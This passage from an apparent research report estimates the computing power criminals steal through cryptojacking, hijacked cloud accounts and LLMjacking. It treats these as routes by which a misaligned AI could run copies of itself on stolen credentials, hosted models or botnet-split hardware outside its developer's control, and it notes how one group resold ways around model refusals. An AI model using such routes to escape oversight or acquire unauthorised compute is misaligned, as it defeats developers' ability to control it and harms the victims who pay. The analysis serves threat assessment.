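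Some of the machines must have been off, slow or already cleaned, and the miner may not have used the whole processor on the rest. An estimate of processing power based on the number of infections would have been about 20 times too high. Few botnets allow this comparison, but the size of the error is the best reason to use mining income instead where the data exist.

Browser mining produced even less, though it reached enormous numbers of people. Coinhive, which ran from 2017 to 2019, supplied a script that website owners could add to their pages. Visitors' computers then mined Monero while the page was open, often without their knowledge. Criminals also planted the script on sites they had broken into. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil compare several studies of browser mining from 2018. Two of them estimated monthly totals of 747 and 1,271 coins, each from around 2,000 websites, while malware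 on infected machines averaged 13,700 coins a month. The browser figures are less reliable because they rest on guesses about how many people visited a site, how long they stayed and what devices they used.

In May 2020 intruders with stolen logins got into several European supercomputing centres, and operators in Britain, Germany and Switzerland shut off access while they investigated. The security team of EGI, a federation of European computing centres, reported that one group of intruders was mining Monero, while the purpose of a second series of break-ins was unclear. The team did not publish the amount mined, so the income method can't be applied, but the machines' specifications set an upper limit on the processing power taken. ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer in Edinburgh, which was among those that went offline, had 118,080 processor cores with a combined peak of about 5 quadrillion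 32-bit operations a second, the equivalent of five H100s. Supercomputers with many accelerators would be worth far more to a thief, though staff at each centre watch what runs on them.

No comparable census seems to exist for 2025 or 2026. *CryptoGuard* (2025), which proposes a way to detect miners on Linux servers, considers miners that exploit cloud computing a greater threat than browser mining. Amazon found a campaign of that kind in its customers' accounts in November 2025. Akamai made the best recent measurement of a single botnet. The botnet, which CFOtech UK calls a large-scale operation, computed 3.3 million hashes a second, or about half an H100-equivalent.

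### What the victim pays and what the thief earns

Mining income is a good measure of how much processing was taken, but a very poor measure of its price. In the best-known comparison, Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022) attributes $8,100 in cryptocurrency to a criminal group called TeamTNT and estimates the cost to its victims at $430,000, or about $53 billed for every dollar mined. Sysdig sells cloud security products, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

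The $430,000 is an estimate, not a total of actual bills. Dark Reading's *Container Supply Chain Attacks Cash In on Cryptojacking* explains that Sysdig calculated the cost of mining one coin on a single rented Amazon server, $11,000, and multiplied it by the roughly 40 coins in the wallets it had found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make* notes that the group may have had other wallets. Those would raise both the gain and the estimated cost without changing the ratio.

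It matters more whether the victims really paid by the hour for those servers. The campaign used more than 10,000 compromised machines, and if some belonged to companies that were running them anyway, the extra bill was much smaller than Sysdig's method implies. The ratio also depends on Monero's price, which in May 2026 was nearly twice the value Sysdig used. At that price, the ratio would fall to about 28 if a coin still took the same amount of server time to mine. When the network grows, a coin takes more server time and the ratio rises again.

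Microsoft also concludes that mining on cloud servers loses money for anyone who pays for them, and reports attacks that cost the targeted organisations more than $300,000 in fees. Whatever the exact ratio, someone who hijacked the processors to run their own software would get computing power that rents for many times what a miner earns from it. At Sysdig's ratio, the Akamai botnet's $26,000 a year would correspond to about $1.4 million in cloud bills. But the 122 desktop processors that match its hash rate would have cost under $80,000 at their launch price, so much of the ratio reflects what cloud companies charge for servers by the hour.

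### How far mining predicts AI use

Mining is among the least demanding jobs a hijacked machine can do. Two gigabytes of memory are enough, and so is a very slow connection, because the mining pool sends only a short description of the puzzle and the machine occasionally sends back a result. If the owner switches the machine off, the thief loses only the guesses it would have made next. A record of successful mining is therefore good evidence that thieves can keep many processors busy, sometimes for years, but weak evidence that they could run a strong language model on them, because that takes far more memory and faster connections.

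Monero income also fails to capture the hardware that matters most for AI. CoinCalculators' *RandomX Algorithm* gives about 5,500 hashes a second for Nvidia's RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card, and 22,000 for an older 16-core AMD processor. The card can do nearly a hundred times as much arithmetic at its peak but earns a quarter as much Monero, so thieves who control graphics cards would sensibly mine something else. Microsoft found that attackers in cloud accounts most often abused three Nvidia data-centre accelerators, the T4, V100 and A100, and it compared their mining speeds using a version of Ethereum. The ceiling of several hundred H100-equivalents applies only to ordinary processors, and a few thousand stolen accelerators could exceed it without appearing in Monero's figures.

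Even for ordinary processors, the cryptojacking record covers only machines that someone chose to use for mining, so it doesn't set an upper bound on what an actor who wanted the processing power itself could steal.

Changes to the mining algorithm can also distort estimates of the processing power taken. FXStreet's *Monero (XMR) hash rate jumped by nearly 200% in seven days* (2019) reported that when Monero adopted RandomX, its hash rate rose from 309 million to 952 million hashes a second within a week, although miners had almost certainly not tripled their hardware. An analyst therefore has to use network and processor hash rates from the same version of the algorithm. Income can also stop while the theft continues. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found that about 72% of the campaigns stopped earning after an algorithm change in April 2018, but an infected machine with outdated software may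 keep computing worthless hashes.

Hidden wallets and throttled miners both lead researchers to underestimate the processing power a thief controls. A thief who spreads income over wallets that researchers never find has more processors than the visible earnings suggest, and the network total is the only upper limit on how many. If a miner uses only a quarter of each processor, its earnings imply a quarter as many machines. This estimate correctly measures the processing taken, but the thief could get up to four times as much by running the same machines at full speed, at least until the owners noticed.

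## Hijacked cloud accounts, rented machines and hosted models

Botnets of home devices contain almost no data-centre accelerators, and income from Monero mining hardly reflects their use. Companies keep these chips in guarded buildings and rent them out by the hour. A thief who hijacks a customer's cloud account can rent them as that customer. Of the common kinds of computing theft, only account hijacking regularly gives criminals access to the hardware on which companies run frontier-scale models.

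### From a stolen credential to a running machine

A cloud credential is a password, key or temporary token that a program sends with each request to the provider. The provider can check whether the credential is genuine and what it permits, but can't be sure who is using it. Developers sometimes leave keys in public code or file stores by mistake, and intruders find others on servers they have broken into. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a group that collected keys for AI services from public code repositories, although intruders more often got in with a stolen cloud credential.

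The thief then finds out what the credential allows. Each user or program in a cloud account has its own permissions, and a key made for one narrow job may not allow its holder to start a machine, so thieves often try to take over a user with broader permissions in the same account. They then check the account's quotas and start machines or query models until the customer or the provider revokes their access.

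Quotas limit how much compute a thief can run on a hijacked account. Providers set them separately for different types of machine, and new customers often have little or no allowance for the largest accelerators until they request more. A small online shop's stolen account might run hundreds of ordinary servers but no H100s. Accounts of companies already working on AI are worth far more to a thief who wants accelerators.

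A quota lets an account rent machines but doesn't reserve them, so a thief's request fails if other customers are using every machine of the requested type. The thief competes with paying customers for accelerators, and demand for the newest ones is high.

Customers and providers can also restrict what a valid credential can do. A customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, can forbid particular types of machine or particular AI models across a whole organisation, regardless of individual users' permissions. ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* notes that cloud platforms can warn customers about unusual spending, but only if the customer has set up the alerts.

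### What intruders requested and what they got

The mining campaign that Amazon found in its customers' accounts in November 2025 shows how little a request reveals about the computing that follows. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* reports that the campaign began on 2 November and that miners were running within 10 minutes of the intruder getting in. The intruder looked up the quotas, tested whether the stolen credentials could start machines, and created 14 scaling groups. In a scaling group, the customer sets a target number of machines and a maximum, and the service starts or stops machines to match the target.

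Each group had a target of 20 machines and a maximum of 999. The targets add up to 280 machines and the maximums to 13,986, but the maximum matters only if something later raises the target. AWS doesn't report how many machines ran. According to AWS, the intruder exhausted the quota for scaling groups and then started more machines individually to use up the remaining quota, so the quotas probably set the limit on the theft.

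The type of machine matters even more than the number. Some of the groups were for ordinary servers, and others were for machines with accelerators, including Nvidia's T4, V100 and A100. One ordinary server that AWS lists from the campaign has 16 virtual processors, which usually means eight physical cores. At 3 billion cycles a second and 32 operations per core per cycle, 280 of those servers come to about 0.2 H100-equivalents. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 280 machines with eight A100s each would come to about 700 H100-equivalents. The published targets therefore fit totals that differ by a factor of more than 3,000. The true figure was almost certainly far below 700, because few accounts have a quota for 2,240 A100s.

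The same intruder also rented processing through a service that runs customers' programs without having them choose a server. In some accounts the intruder created more than 50 clusters. AWS's example order is for 10 copies of the mining program, each with 16 virtual processors. If 50 clusters each had such an order and AWS filled them all, the intruder had 8,000 virtual processors, equivalent to about 0.4 H100s.

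Intruders can start machines within seconds. Sysdig (2024) reported an attack that launched more than 500 mining machines in 20 seconds. Accelerators are harder to get, as another intrusion from the same month as the AWS campaign shows. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes how an intruder broke into a company's AWS account on 28 November 2025, using credentials the company had left in public file storage, and gained administrator access within eight minutes. Brucato and Clark, who work for Sysdig, concluded from the speed and some odd mistakes in the intruder's code that a language model had written much of it.

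The intruder tried five times to start a machine with eight H100s. Each attempt failed with an error meaning that Amazon had none available in the requested location. The intruder was apparently trying to get the same machine each time, so success would have yielded eight H100s rather than forty. The intruder then started an older type of machine with eight A100s, which Amazon rents out for $32.77 an hour.

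Those eight A100s could do as much arithmetic as 2.5 H100s. They had 320 gigabytes of memory in total, which is enough for many open-weight models but not for one with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each. The intruder shut the machine down after five minutes, and Brucato and Clark could not establish why. In total, the intruder stole about 0.2 H100-hours of accelerator time, which would have cost $2.73 to rent. The intruder had prepared a script to train a model on the machine, but the script relied on a code repository that doesn't exist, so it might not have worked.

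The case is good evidence that administrator rights don't guarantee access to accelerators, but we can't infer much from it about how often thieves fail to get them, because free capacity varies by hour and region. Microsoft found that attackers in cloud accounts often mined on T4s, V100s and A100s, so many do succeed, at least with older chips.

### Larger thefts

In January 2024 Europol announced that Ukrainian police had arrested a 29-year-old man suspected of mining more than $2 million in cryptocurrency on hijacked cloud accounts. The Ukrainian police said he had created over a million virtual machines, which are shares of physical servers that behave like separate computers. If both figures are right, each virtual machine earned about $2 on average, so most must have been small or short-lived. The million is a cumulative count, like the totals for old PC botnets, and probably only a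 small fraction of the machines were running at any one time.

Charles O. Parks III, an American, obtained cloud computing on a similar scale through accounts he opened himself rather than hijacked. According to US prosecutors, he used several names, including those of companies he had set up, and talked two large providers into giving him higher limits and letting him pay later. He left more than $3.5 million in charges unpaid, mined nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, and pleaded guilty to wire fraud. At $32.77 an hour per machine, $3.5 million would rent about 12 machines with eight A100s each for a year, equivalent to 30 H100s. Parks rented other machines at other prices, so this only gives a sense of scale.

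Parks's providers billed less than $4 for every dollar he mined, compared with $53 in Sysdig's estimate for TeamTNT. He mined in 2021, when cryptocurrency prices were high and graphics hardware could still earn well from Ether. Because the ratio varies this much, a single figure can't reliably convert criminals' income into cloud bills. The case also shows that fraudsters can get their quotas raised by convincing the provider that their business is genuine, whereas a thief with a stolen credential usually inherits the victim's limit.

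Attackers in the ShadowRay campaigns needed no cloud credentials to take over clusters running Ray, open-source software that spreads AI work across a group of machines. Ray's developers designed it to run inside a protected network, but some organisations connected their clusters directly to the internet, where strangers could submit work to them. In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that intruders had taken over hundreds of clusters, in many cases to mine cryptocurrency. In November 2025 it described a second campaign, in which the malware spread from one cluster to the next, and counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet.

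That last number includes servers that nobody had broken into and presumably many without accelerators, so it is easy to misuse. A hijacked AI cluster has advantages over a hijacked account. The machines are already running, so the thief needs neither spare quota nor free capacity, and they often have accelerators and fast connections between them because the owner bought or rented them for AI. However, the thief has to share them with the owner's work, and people who pay for accelerators tend to notice when their jobs slow down.

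### Using a model that someone else runs

LLMjacking avoids the shortage of accelerators. The provider already has the model loaded on running machines, so its size is no obstacle, and the victim pays for each token the model reads or writes. The quota still applies, but here it limits tokens or requests per minute.

In the intrusion of 28 November 2025, the intruder used the victim's account to query several hosted models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, before trying to rent any accelerators. Brucato and Clark report no shortage of capacity for those queries. Within minutes, the intruder could use some of the strongest models then on sale, but could not get a machine with H100s.

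Some providers require customers to request access to a model before using it. Sysdig found that this hardly slows thieves down. In the first attacks it observed, the thieves used models that the victim had already enabled. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports that within months they were trying to enable new models themselves.

Most of the early use was frivolous. About 95% of the prompts that Sysdig examined in 2024 were for role-play, much of it sexual. A student in Russia, where sanctions had cut off legal access to the service, used stolen access for a university project. This demand was enough to create a market for stolen access, but these prompts show little about what a more purposeful user could do with it.

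Intruders sometimes overlook the more valuable resource on a hijacked server. In June 2026 the security company Darktrace found a Monero miner on a customer's server, according to SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026). The server passed queries to AI models hosted by Amazon and had permission to use them, but Darktrace saw the intruder use the server only to mine. The next day somebody tried to list and query models through another user in the same organisation and failed. Darktrace found no proof that the two events were connected.

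### Worst cases and observed costs

The best-known figures for the cost of LLMjacking began as calculations rather than bills. When Sysdig first described the practice in May 2024, it estimated that an attack could cost a victim over $46,000 a day. The estimate assumes that the thief uses an older Claude model at the maximum rate in four of Amazon's regions, without a pause:

*500,000 tokens a minute × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions × $0.016 per 1,000 tokens = $46,080.*

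The price is the average of the rates for input and output, so the formula also assumes equal amounts of each. Sysdig later raised the figure to more than $100,000 a day because a newer model, Claude 3 Opus, cost nearly three times as much. Both figures are estimates of what a quota allowed, and neither comes from a victim's bill.

Sysdig's figure of $30,000 in three hours has a firmer basis because it starts from actual queries. Sysdig's *2024 Global Threat Year-in-Review* (2024) counts 80,000 calls in a three-hour burst in July 2024 and estimates their cost at $24,000 to $30,000. The press release presented the upper end of that range as a bill that one victim had to pay. Sysdig's article from September gives 61,000 requests for what seems to be the same burst, which would cost about $18,000 to $23,000 at the same rate per call.

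By 2026 investigators were finding larger charges than those in Sysdig's worst cases. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on incidents that Mandiant, the company's incident-response business, handled that year. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, charges in some of them exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and the total at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access. In one case, a thief made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours and ran up nearly $1 million in token costs.

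That is about $125,000 an hour, or 30 times the hourly rate in Sysdig's $100,000-a-day scenario. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* claims that businesses can run up bills of $100,000 "in minutes". At $125,000 an hour, a bill that size would take about 48 minutes, so the claim is defensible for the worst incident but not for a typical one. Each call cost about $2, compared with 30 to 38 cents in Sysdig's estimate for 2024. Longer prompts probably explain much of the increase, since software agents often send a model the whole history of a task at every step.

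### The trade in stolen access

Many of the people who steal access to AI models resell it through a gateway, a server that forwards customers' queries to the model with a stolen credential. The customers never see the credential, and the operator can combine many victims' accounts into one service.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over a network of this kind, which it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, members found customers' credentials in public sources, used them to get into AI services, altered what the services would do and resold the access. Buyers also received instructions for making forbidden content, including sexual images of celebrities. A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on, and in February 2025 the company named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong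 Kong and Vietnam.

Microsoft didn't publish how much computing the group used. Its lawyers received an email claiming that one gateway had more than 3,500 users, but several of the people who wrote to the lawyers were suspected members trying to blame one another. The case is better evidence about safeguards, because Microsoft's model refused to produce certain content for legitimate customers, and the group sold access along with ways to get around those refusals.

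*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a more commercial operation. Cohen and Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, set up decoy AI servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. The two researchers traced part of the activity to a marketplace that offered models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. One set of machines searched the internet for unprotected AI servers, another tested whether the servers worked, and the marketplace sold access to them.

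The 35,000 sessions measure how much interest attackers took in the decoys, not how much computing they stole. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign that was apparently looking for ways into companies' internal systems. Pillar also sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits if such attacks seem common. The prices are more informative, because a marketplace can keep charging half the normal rate only if somebody else is paying for the tokens.

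Google found a lower price in 2026. A service called Jet Night sold unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. Google believes the service could make a profit only by using stolen keys. One of its suppliers was the thief behind the bill of nearly $1 million. Sysdig estimates that one person makes 500 to 1,000 calls a day, so half a million calls would be a day's use for 500 to 1,000 customers. At $60 a month, those customers would pay $1,000 to $2,000 for that day, while the victim owed nearly $1 million. Heavy users of agents make many more calls than Sysdig assumed, which would widen the gap. The gap is already much wider than in cryptojacking, but the thief pays none of the bill.

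### Exposed self-hosted models

Some organisations run open-weight models on their own servers, often with the free program Ollama. If they connect a server to the internet without requiring a password, anyone can use the model. Cohen and Fogel report that attackers begin trying to exploit such servers within hours of the servers appearing in public internet scans. The owner is not billed for tokens, and the thief can use only as much computing power as the owner's hardware provides.

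In June 2026 Sysdig described attackers who used an exposed Ollama server to power an automated attack tool, according to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*. The attackers were still testing the tool, and Sysdig didn't see them use it against another organisation. This is closer than role-play to how a misaligned AI might use a stolen model, because the tool acted on the model's output.

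Thieves normally have to use whichever model the owner has installed. But Le Café du Geek's *LLMjacking* reports Google's finding that attackers used scripts to find exposed Ollama servers and install models of their own choice on them. This is the nearest known criminal equivalent to an AI placing its own weights on somebody else's hardware. The published accounts don't give the size of those models or the type of server, and both matter for the estimate. Many people run Ollama on a single workstation, which could hold a small model but nothing near a trillion parameters.

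### One bill in tokens and agents

The bill of nearly $1 million can be used to estimate how many AI agents a thief could run on stolen access. An agent here is a program that repeatedly sends a task and its history to a model and carries out the action the model chooses. The estimate requires a token price, but Google's published figures don't include the model or the rate. The estimate below therefore uses Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.5 when it launched in late 2025, which was $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. It also assumes the model writes 50 tokens a second for each query.

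Rounding the case to $1 million, 500,000 calls and eight hours gives $2 per call and about 17 new calls every second. The number of calls in progress at one time is then

*calls in progress = new calls per second × output tokens per call ÷ 50.*

The bill doesn't separate input charges from output charges, so the table covers three possible splits that each total $2 per call.

| Output tokens per call | Input tokens per call | Total tokens | Calls in progress at one time |
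|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 395,000 | 198 billion | 350 |
| 5,000 | 375,000 | 190 billion | 1,700 |
| 27,000 | 267,000 | 147 billion | 9,300 |

The top two rows are more typical of agents, which read a long history at each step and often write only a short instruction. Going by those rows, the stolen access could support several hundred to a couple of thousand agents running continuously. If each agent spent half its time waiting for other programs to finish, the same number of calls could support twice as many agents.

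The token totals are the least certain part of the table. If the model cost three times as much, the same money would buy a third as many tokens. The thief's customers may well have used a more expensive model than the table assumes, because an average input of nearly 400,000 tokens is very long. Providers also give large discounts for repeated text, which would push the total up. The number of agents in the top row is more certain because it depends on the number of calls and the length of the answers, not on the price.

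Even several hundred agents is a lot compared with what home devices could support. An infected TV box could run only a very weak model, but with access stolen from one organisation, Jet Night gave its customers hundreds of simultaneous answers from models it advertised as the most advanced available. Sysdig's worst case from 2024 suggests a similar scale. A quota of 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions, split equally between input and output, would have supported about 330 streams, each producing 50 tokens a second.

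### What the provider can see and stop

A thief who uses a hosted model depends on the provider for every token. The provider receives each query in readable form, can run automatic checks on queries and answers, and can revoke the credential at any time. Revoking it stops all the agents that rely on it, whereas the owner of an infected TV box can switch off only that box. Jet Night announced several outages to its customers, and Google thinks they probably happened because victims had found the theft and revoked their keys.

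Gateways reduce this dependence on any one victim, because an operator with many credentials can lose one and keep the service running. The provider may also have trouble recognising theft, because a stolen query to a language model looks much like a legitimate one, whereas mining puts a characteristic load on a processor. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told IT Brew that a thief who used 2 billion tokens a day might cause a visible spike, while one who used far fewer could escape notice. A few agents are therefore easier to sustain than the hundreds in the example.

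An AI system sold through such a service could use this route to run copies of itself. It would need a stolen credential and an ordinary server for the program that sends the queries, stores the history and carries out the actions. Each query would go to the same weights in the provider's data centre that serve paying customers, so the AI would not have to steal its weights, move hundreds of gigabytes or find an accelerator. To make another copy, it would only have to start the program again with its own instructions and notes.

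For similar reasons, Bollinger and colleagues argue that the theft of weights is becoming a less central concern than what an agent does with access to a hosted model. They also think the most reliable place to detect an AI outside its developer's control is at the few companies that host the strongest models. The argument is persuasive for a model that only those companies run, but a model's host isn't always its developer. The November 2025 intruder used Anthropic's models through Amazon, so a developer looking for a runaway copy might need several cloud providers to search their traffic.

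An AI can't use LLMjacking to reach a model that its developer has never put on sale, unless it can get into the developer's own systems. The AI also gets only the version that the provider serves. The provider can add filters, change the model or withdraw it, and every copy would be affected. Storm-2139 got around some filters, but its members still needed Microsoft to keep answering their queries. To avoid depending on a provider, an AI would have to run a model on hardware it controlled, and would then face the problems of memory and scarce accelerators that LLMjacking avoids.

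## Whether stolen commodity hardware could run a frontier-scale model

Home computers and general-purpose servers are much easier to steal than data-centre accelerators. Their combined memory is enough to hold a frontier-scale model, so the harder problem is generating output at a useful speed.

### How much memory a large model takes

The size of a model's weights follows from their number and precision:

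*bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.*

Mistral Large 4 is a convenient example because its French developer publishes its size. It is open-weight, so anyone can download the weights and run them, and news.at's *Mistral Large 4* dates their release to 29 October 2026. Mistral (2026) gives a total of 1.05 trillion parameters, which would fill 2,100 gigabytes at 16 bits each, 1,050 at 8 bits and 525 at 4 bits.

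The model is a mixture of experts. It contains 128 specialised sub-networks but uses only four of them at each step, plus one that is always active, so only about 52 billion parameters take part in producing each token. (Mistral gave 49 billion for the October preview. The higher figure also counts the layers that convert tokens into numbers and back.) Activating only a few experts saves arithmetic and bandwidth but not memory, because the choice of experts changes from token to token and the machine needs all 128 available.

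The files people download are larger than the formula's estimate. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide from a company that compresses models, lists a 4-bit file of 605 gigabytes, and Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) gives about 610 for Mistral's own version. Unsloth's file averages 4.6 bits per parameter because such files keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so Unsloth's file fits with about 35 to spare.

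Those 35 gigabytes have to hold the working memory for every conversation. For each token it has read or written, a language model stores intermediate values in every layer and uses them to produce the next one. A typical conventional design has 60 layers, each storing two sets of 1,024 values at two bytes per value:

*60 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 = about 250,000 bytes per token.*

With those dimensions, the server could hold one conversation of 140,000 tokens or 14 conversations of 10,000 each. Some newer designs store several times less per token, so one machine could run more agents.

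Quantisation, which stores weights in fewer bits, can go well below 4 bits per weight. Unsloth tested how often each compressed version of Large 4 has the same most likely next token as the original.

| Version | File size | Average bits per parameter | Agreement with the original | Memory recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest 1-bit | 233 GB | 1.8 | 90.6% | 256 GB |
| Smallest 2-bit | 302 GB | 2.3 | 93.9% | 310 GB |
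| Largest 3-bit | 493 GB | 3.8 | 96.6% | 500 GB |
| 4-bit | 605 GB | 4.6 | 97.8% | 630 GB |

The smallest version disagrees with the original on about one token in 11, and the 4-bit version on about one in 45. Unsloth's figure of 91% "top-1 accuracy" for the smallest version measures this token agreement, not how many problems it solves compared with the original. Many of the disagreements are harmless, such as a choice between two synonyms, but an agent that writes thousands of tokens of code has many chances to go wrong, and one bad token can spoil everything after it.

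Milder compression can also hurt performance on long tasks. Mistral found that the 4-bit version of its previous model, Large 3, performed about as well as the 8-bit version up to 64,000 tokens of context, but its performance dropped beyond that length, which agents often exceed.

Even so, heavy compression gives a thief more hardware to choose from. In November 2025 an intruder rented eight A100s with a total of 320 gigabytes of memory, which could hold either of the two smallest versions.

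Other open-weight models need much less. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* lists Mistral Large 3 at 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active. NVIDIA (2026) describes the 128-billion-parameter Mistral Medium 3.5 as dense, meaning it uses every parameter for each token. The table also includes two models from the Chinese company Alibaba that Air and colleagues used in their replication tests. The last column assumes home graphics cards with 6 gigabytes of free memory.

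| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Weights at 4 bits | Home cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 525 GB | 88 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 338 GB | 57 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 128 billion | 128 billion | 64 GB | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 10 billion | 61 GB | 11 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 14 GB | 3 |

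People who run these models usually provide more memory than the minimum. Air and colleagues ran the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on two H100s. *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, a recipe for the popular model-serving program vLLM, specifies two H200s with 141 gigabytes of memory each to run a model of nearly the same size at 8 bits.

The sizes of the strongest closed models are unpublished, but one to ten trillion parameters is a plausible guess. At 4 bits per parameter, such models would need 500 to 5,000 gigabytes of memory, or one to eight servers with eight H100s each. Large 4 stands in for these models only in size. In a blind comparison that Mistral itself published, graders preferred code by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4's in 78% of cases.

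### Splitting the model across homes

A graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory might have 6 free while the display and the owner's programs are using the rest. Large 4 would then need at least 88 such cards, or 101 to hold the actual 4-bit file.

The usual way to divide a model across distant machines is pipeline parallelism. Each machine holds a group of consecutive layers, runs them and passes the intermediate result to the next machine. The last machine produces a token and sends it back to the first, which starts work on the next token. An alternative, tensor parallelism, divides every layer among all the machines, which must then exchange results many times per token. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, consider tensor parallelism practical only inside a single machine or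 a tightly connected group.

If each hop between homes takes 50 milliseconds, a trip through the chain takes

*88 hops × 0.05 seconds = 4.4 seconds per token,*

before any card has calculated anything. A 1,000-token answer would take 73 minutes. An agent that had to write 50,000 tokens to finish a job would need two and a half days, and faster cards would hardly help, because each token depends on the one before it.

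If Large 4 has about 60 layers, the estimate is too favorable to the thief. Each layer would take up nearly 9 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is too much for one of these cards, so some layers would have to be divided between homes and each token would need more crossings.

An operator could shorten the delay by choosing machines near each other. At 10 milliseconds per hop, the same 88-card chain would take 0.9 seconds per token. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this with volunteers' machines, keeping each chain within one region and as short as possible. An operator would also pick the cards with the most memory. Eighteen cards with 30 gigabytes free on each could replace the 88, though very few infected PCs have such a card.

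The chain also breaks whenever one of its machines goes offline. If each stays online for 10 hours on average and they drop out independently, a chain of 88 breaks every

*10 hours ÷ 88 = 6.8 minutes.*

At 4.4 seconds per token, that is enough time for 93 tokens, or about one paragraph. Adding machines makes every token slower and also makes breaks more frequent, so the output between breaks falls with the square of the chain's length:

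*tokens between breaks = average time online ÷ (machines² × time per hop).*

| Model | Cards | Seconds per token | Time between breaks | Tokens between breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits | 88 | 4.4 | 7 minutes | 93 |
| Mistral Large 3 at 4 bits | 57 | 2.9 | 11 minutes | 220 |
| Mistral Large 4, smallest version | 39 | 2.0 | 15 minutes | 470 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B at 4 bits | 11 | 0.55 | 55 minutes | 5,950 |
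| Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits | 3 | 0.15 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 80,000 |

A model one-eighth the size can therefore generate about 64 times as much text before something fails. On home machines, this is a stronger reason to choose a smaller model than the memory it saves.

Spare copies can keep the chain going. If a replacement card needs 8 minutes to download its 6 gigabytes over a connection of 100 megabits a second, each position in the chain is empty 1.3% of the time. All 88 positions are filled at once only 31% of the time with one card per position, but 98.5% of the time with two, which requires 88 more cards.

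The result is sensitive to download speed. If the replacement had to fetch its part of the model from another infected home at 20 megabits a second, the download would take 40 minutes. Two cards per position would then keep the chain complete only 71% of the time, and the operator would need three per position, or 264 in all, to reach 98%. A new card also has to rebuild its share of every conversation's working memory, unless the spare has been keeping a duplicate. Home PCs also don't drop out independently, since people in the same region tend to switch them off at about the same time each night.

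The hypothetical botnet of a million PCs in the capacity formula had 8,000 usable cards, enough for 45 chains with two cards per position. So a botnet of this size could run a frontier-scale model, but the model would still generate only one token every few seconds in any single conversation.

### What batching can and cannot fix

While a result travels between two homes, the cards behind it can work on other conversations. Serving many conversations together is called batching, and it raises a chain's total output. Chen and colleagues model the time for each hop as

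*time per hop = delay + conversations × data per conversation ÷ link speed.*

In the test, 32 conversations sent 416 kilobytes between neighbouring machines at each step, or 13 kilobytes each. At a home upload speed of 20 megabits a second, one conversation's data take about 5 milliseconds to send, much less than the 50-millisecond delay. Sending all 32 together takes 170 milliseconds on top of that delay. Batching them this way slows every conversation, because a token for each would need 19 seconds to get through 88 machines.

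A better arrangement sends results in small groups to keep the links busy. The upload link would then limit the whole chain to about 190 tokens a second. But each trip would still take nearly five seconds, so reaching that rate would require about 900 conversations at once. With the typical dimensions used above and 10,000 tokens per conversation, their working memory would take up about 2,200 gigabytes, four times as much as the weights, and the operator would have to lengthen the chain again to hold it.

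Chen and colleagues intend their system, BloomBee, for jobs where nobody is waiting for the result, such as processing large collections of documents. A botnet could plausibly do that kind of work. But an agent trying to break into a network or respond to a defender has to generate a single chain of reasoning quickly, and batching doesn't speed that up.

Reading long inputs adds a separate delay. An agent may start with a history of 100,000 tokens. At 13 kilobytes per token, every machine in the chain has to pass on 1.3 gigabytes, which takes about nine minutes at 20 megabits a second, even if the machines work on successive parts of the text in parallel. The chain can keep the resulting working memory for later steps, but only until a machine without a duplicate drops out.

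Speculative decoding reduces the delay more directly. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If it accepts three tokens per trip, the 88-card chain produces 0.7 tokens a second instead of 0.23. But the predicted tokens add to the data sent over every link. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary speculative decoding reduced throughput over slow connections, so BloomBee discards unpromising predictions before sending them.

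### Speeds that researchers have measured

Petals, a project from 2022, showed that strangers could jointly run a large model over the internet by contributing graphics cards. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) puts Petals' speed at roughly one step a second for BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Large 4 has six times as many parameters, although it uses fewer per token.

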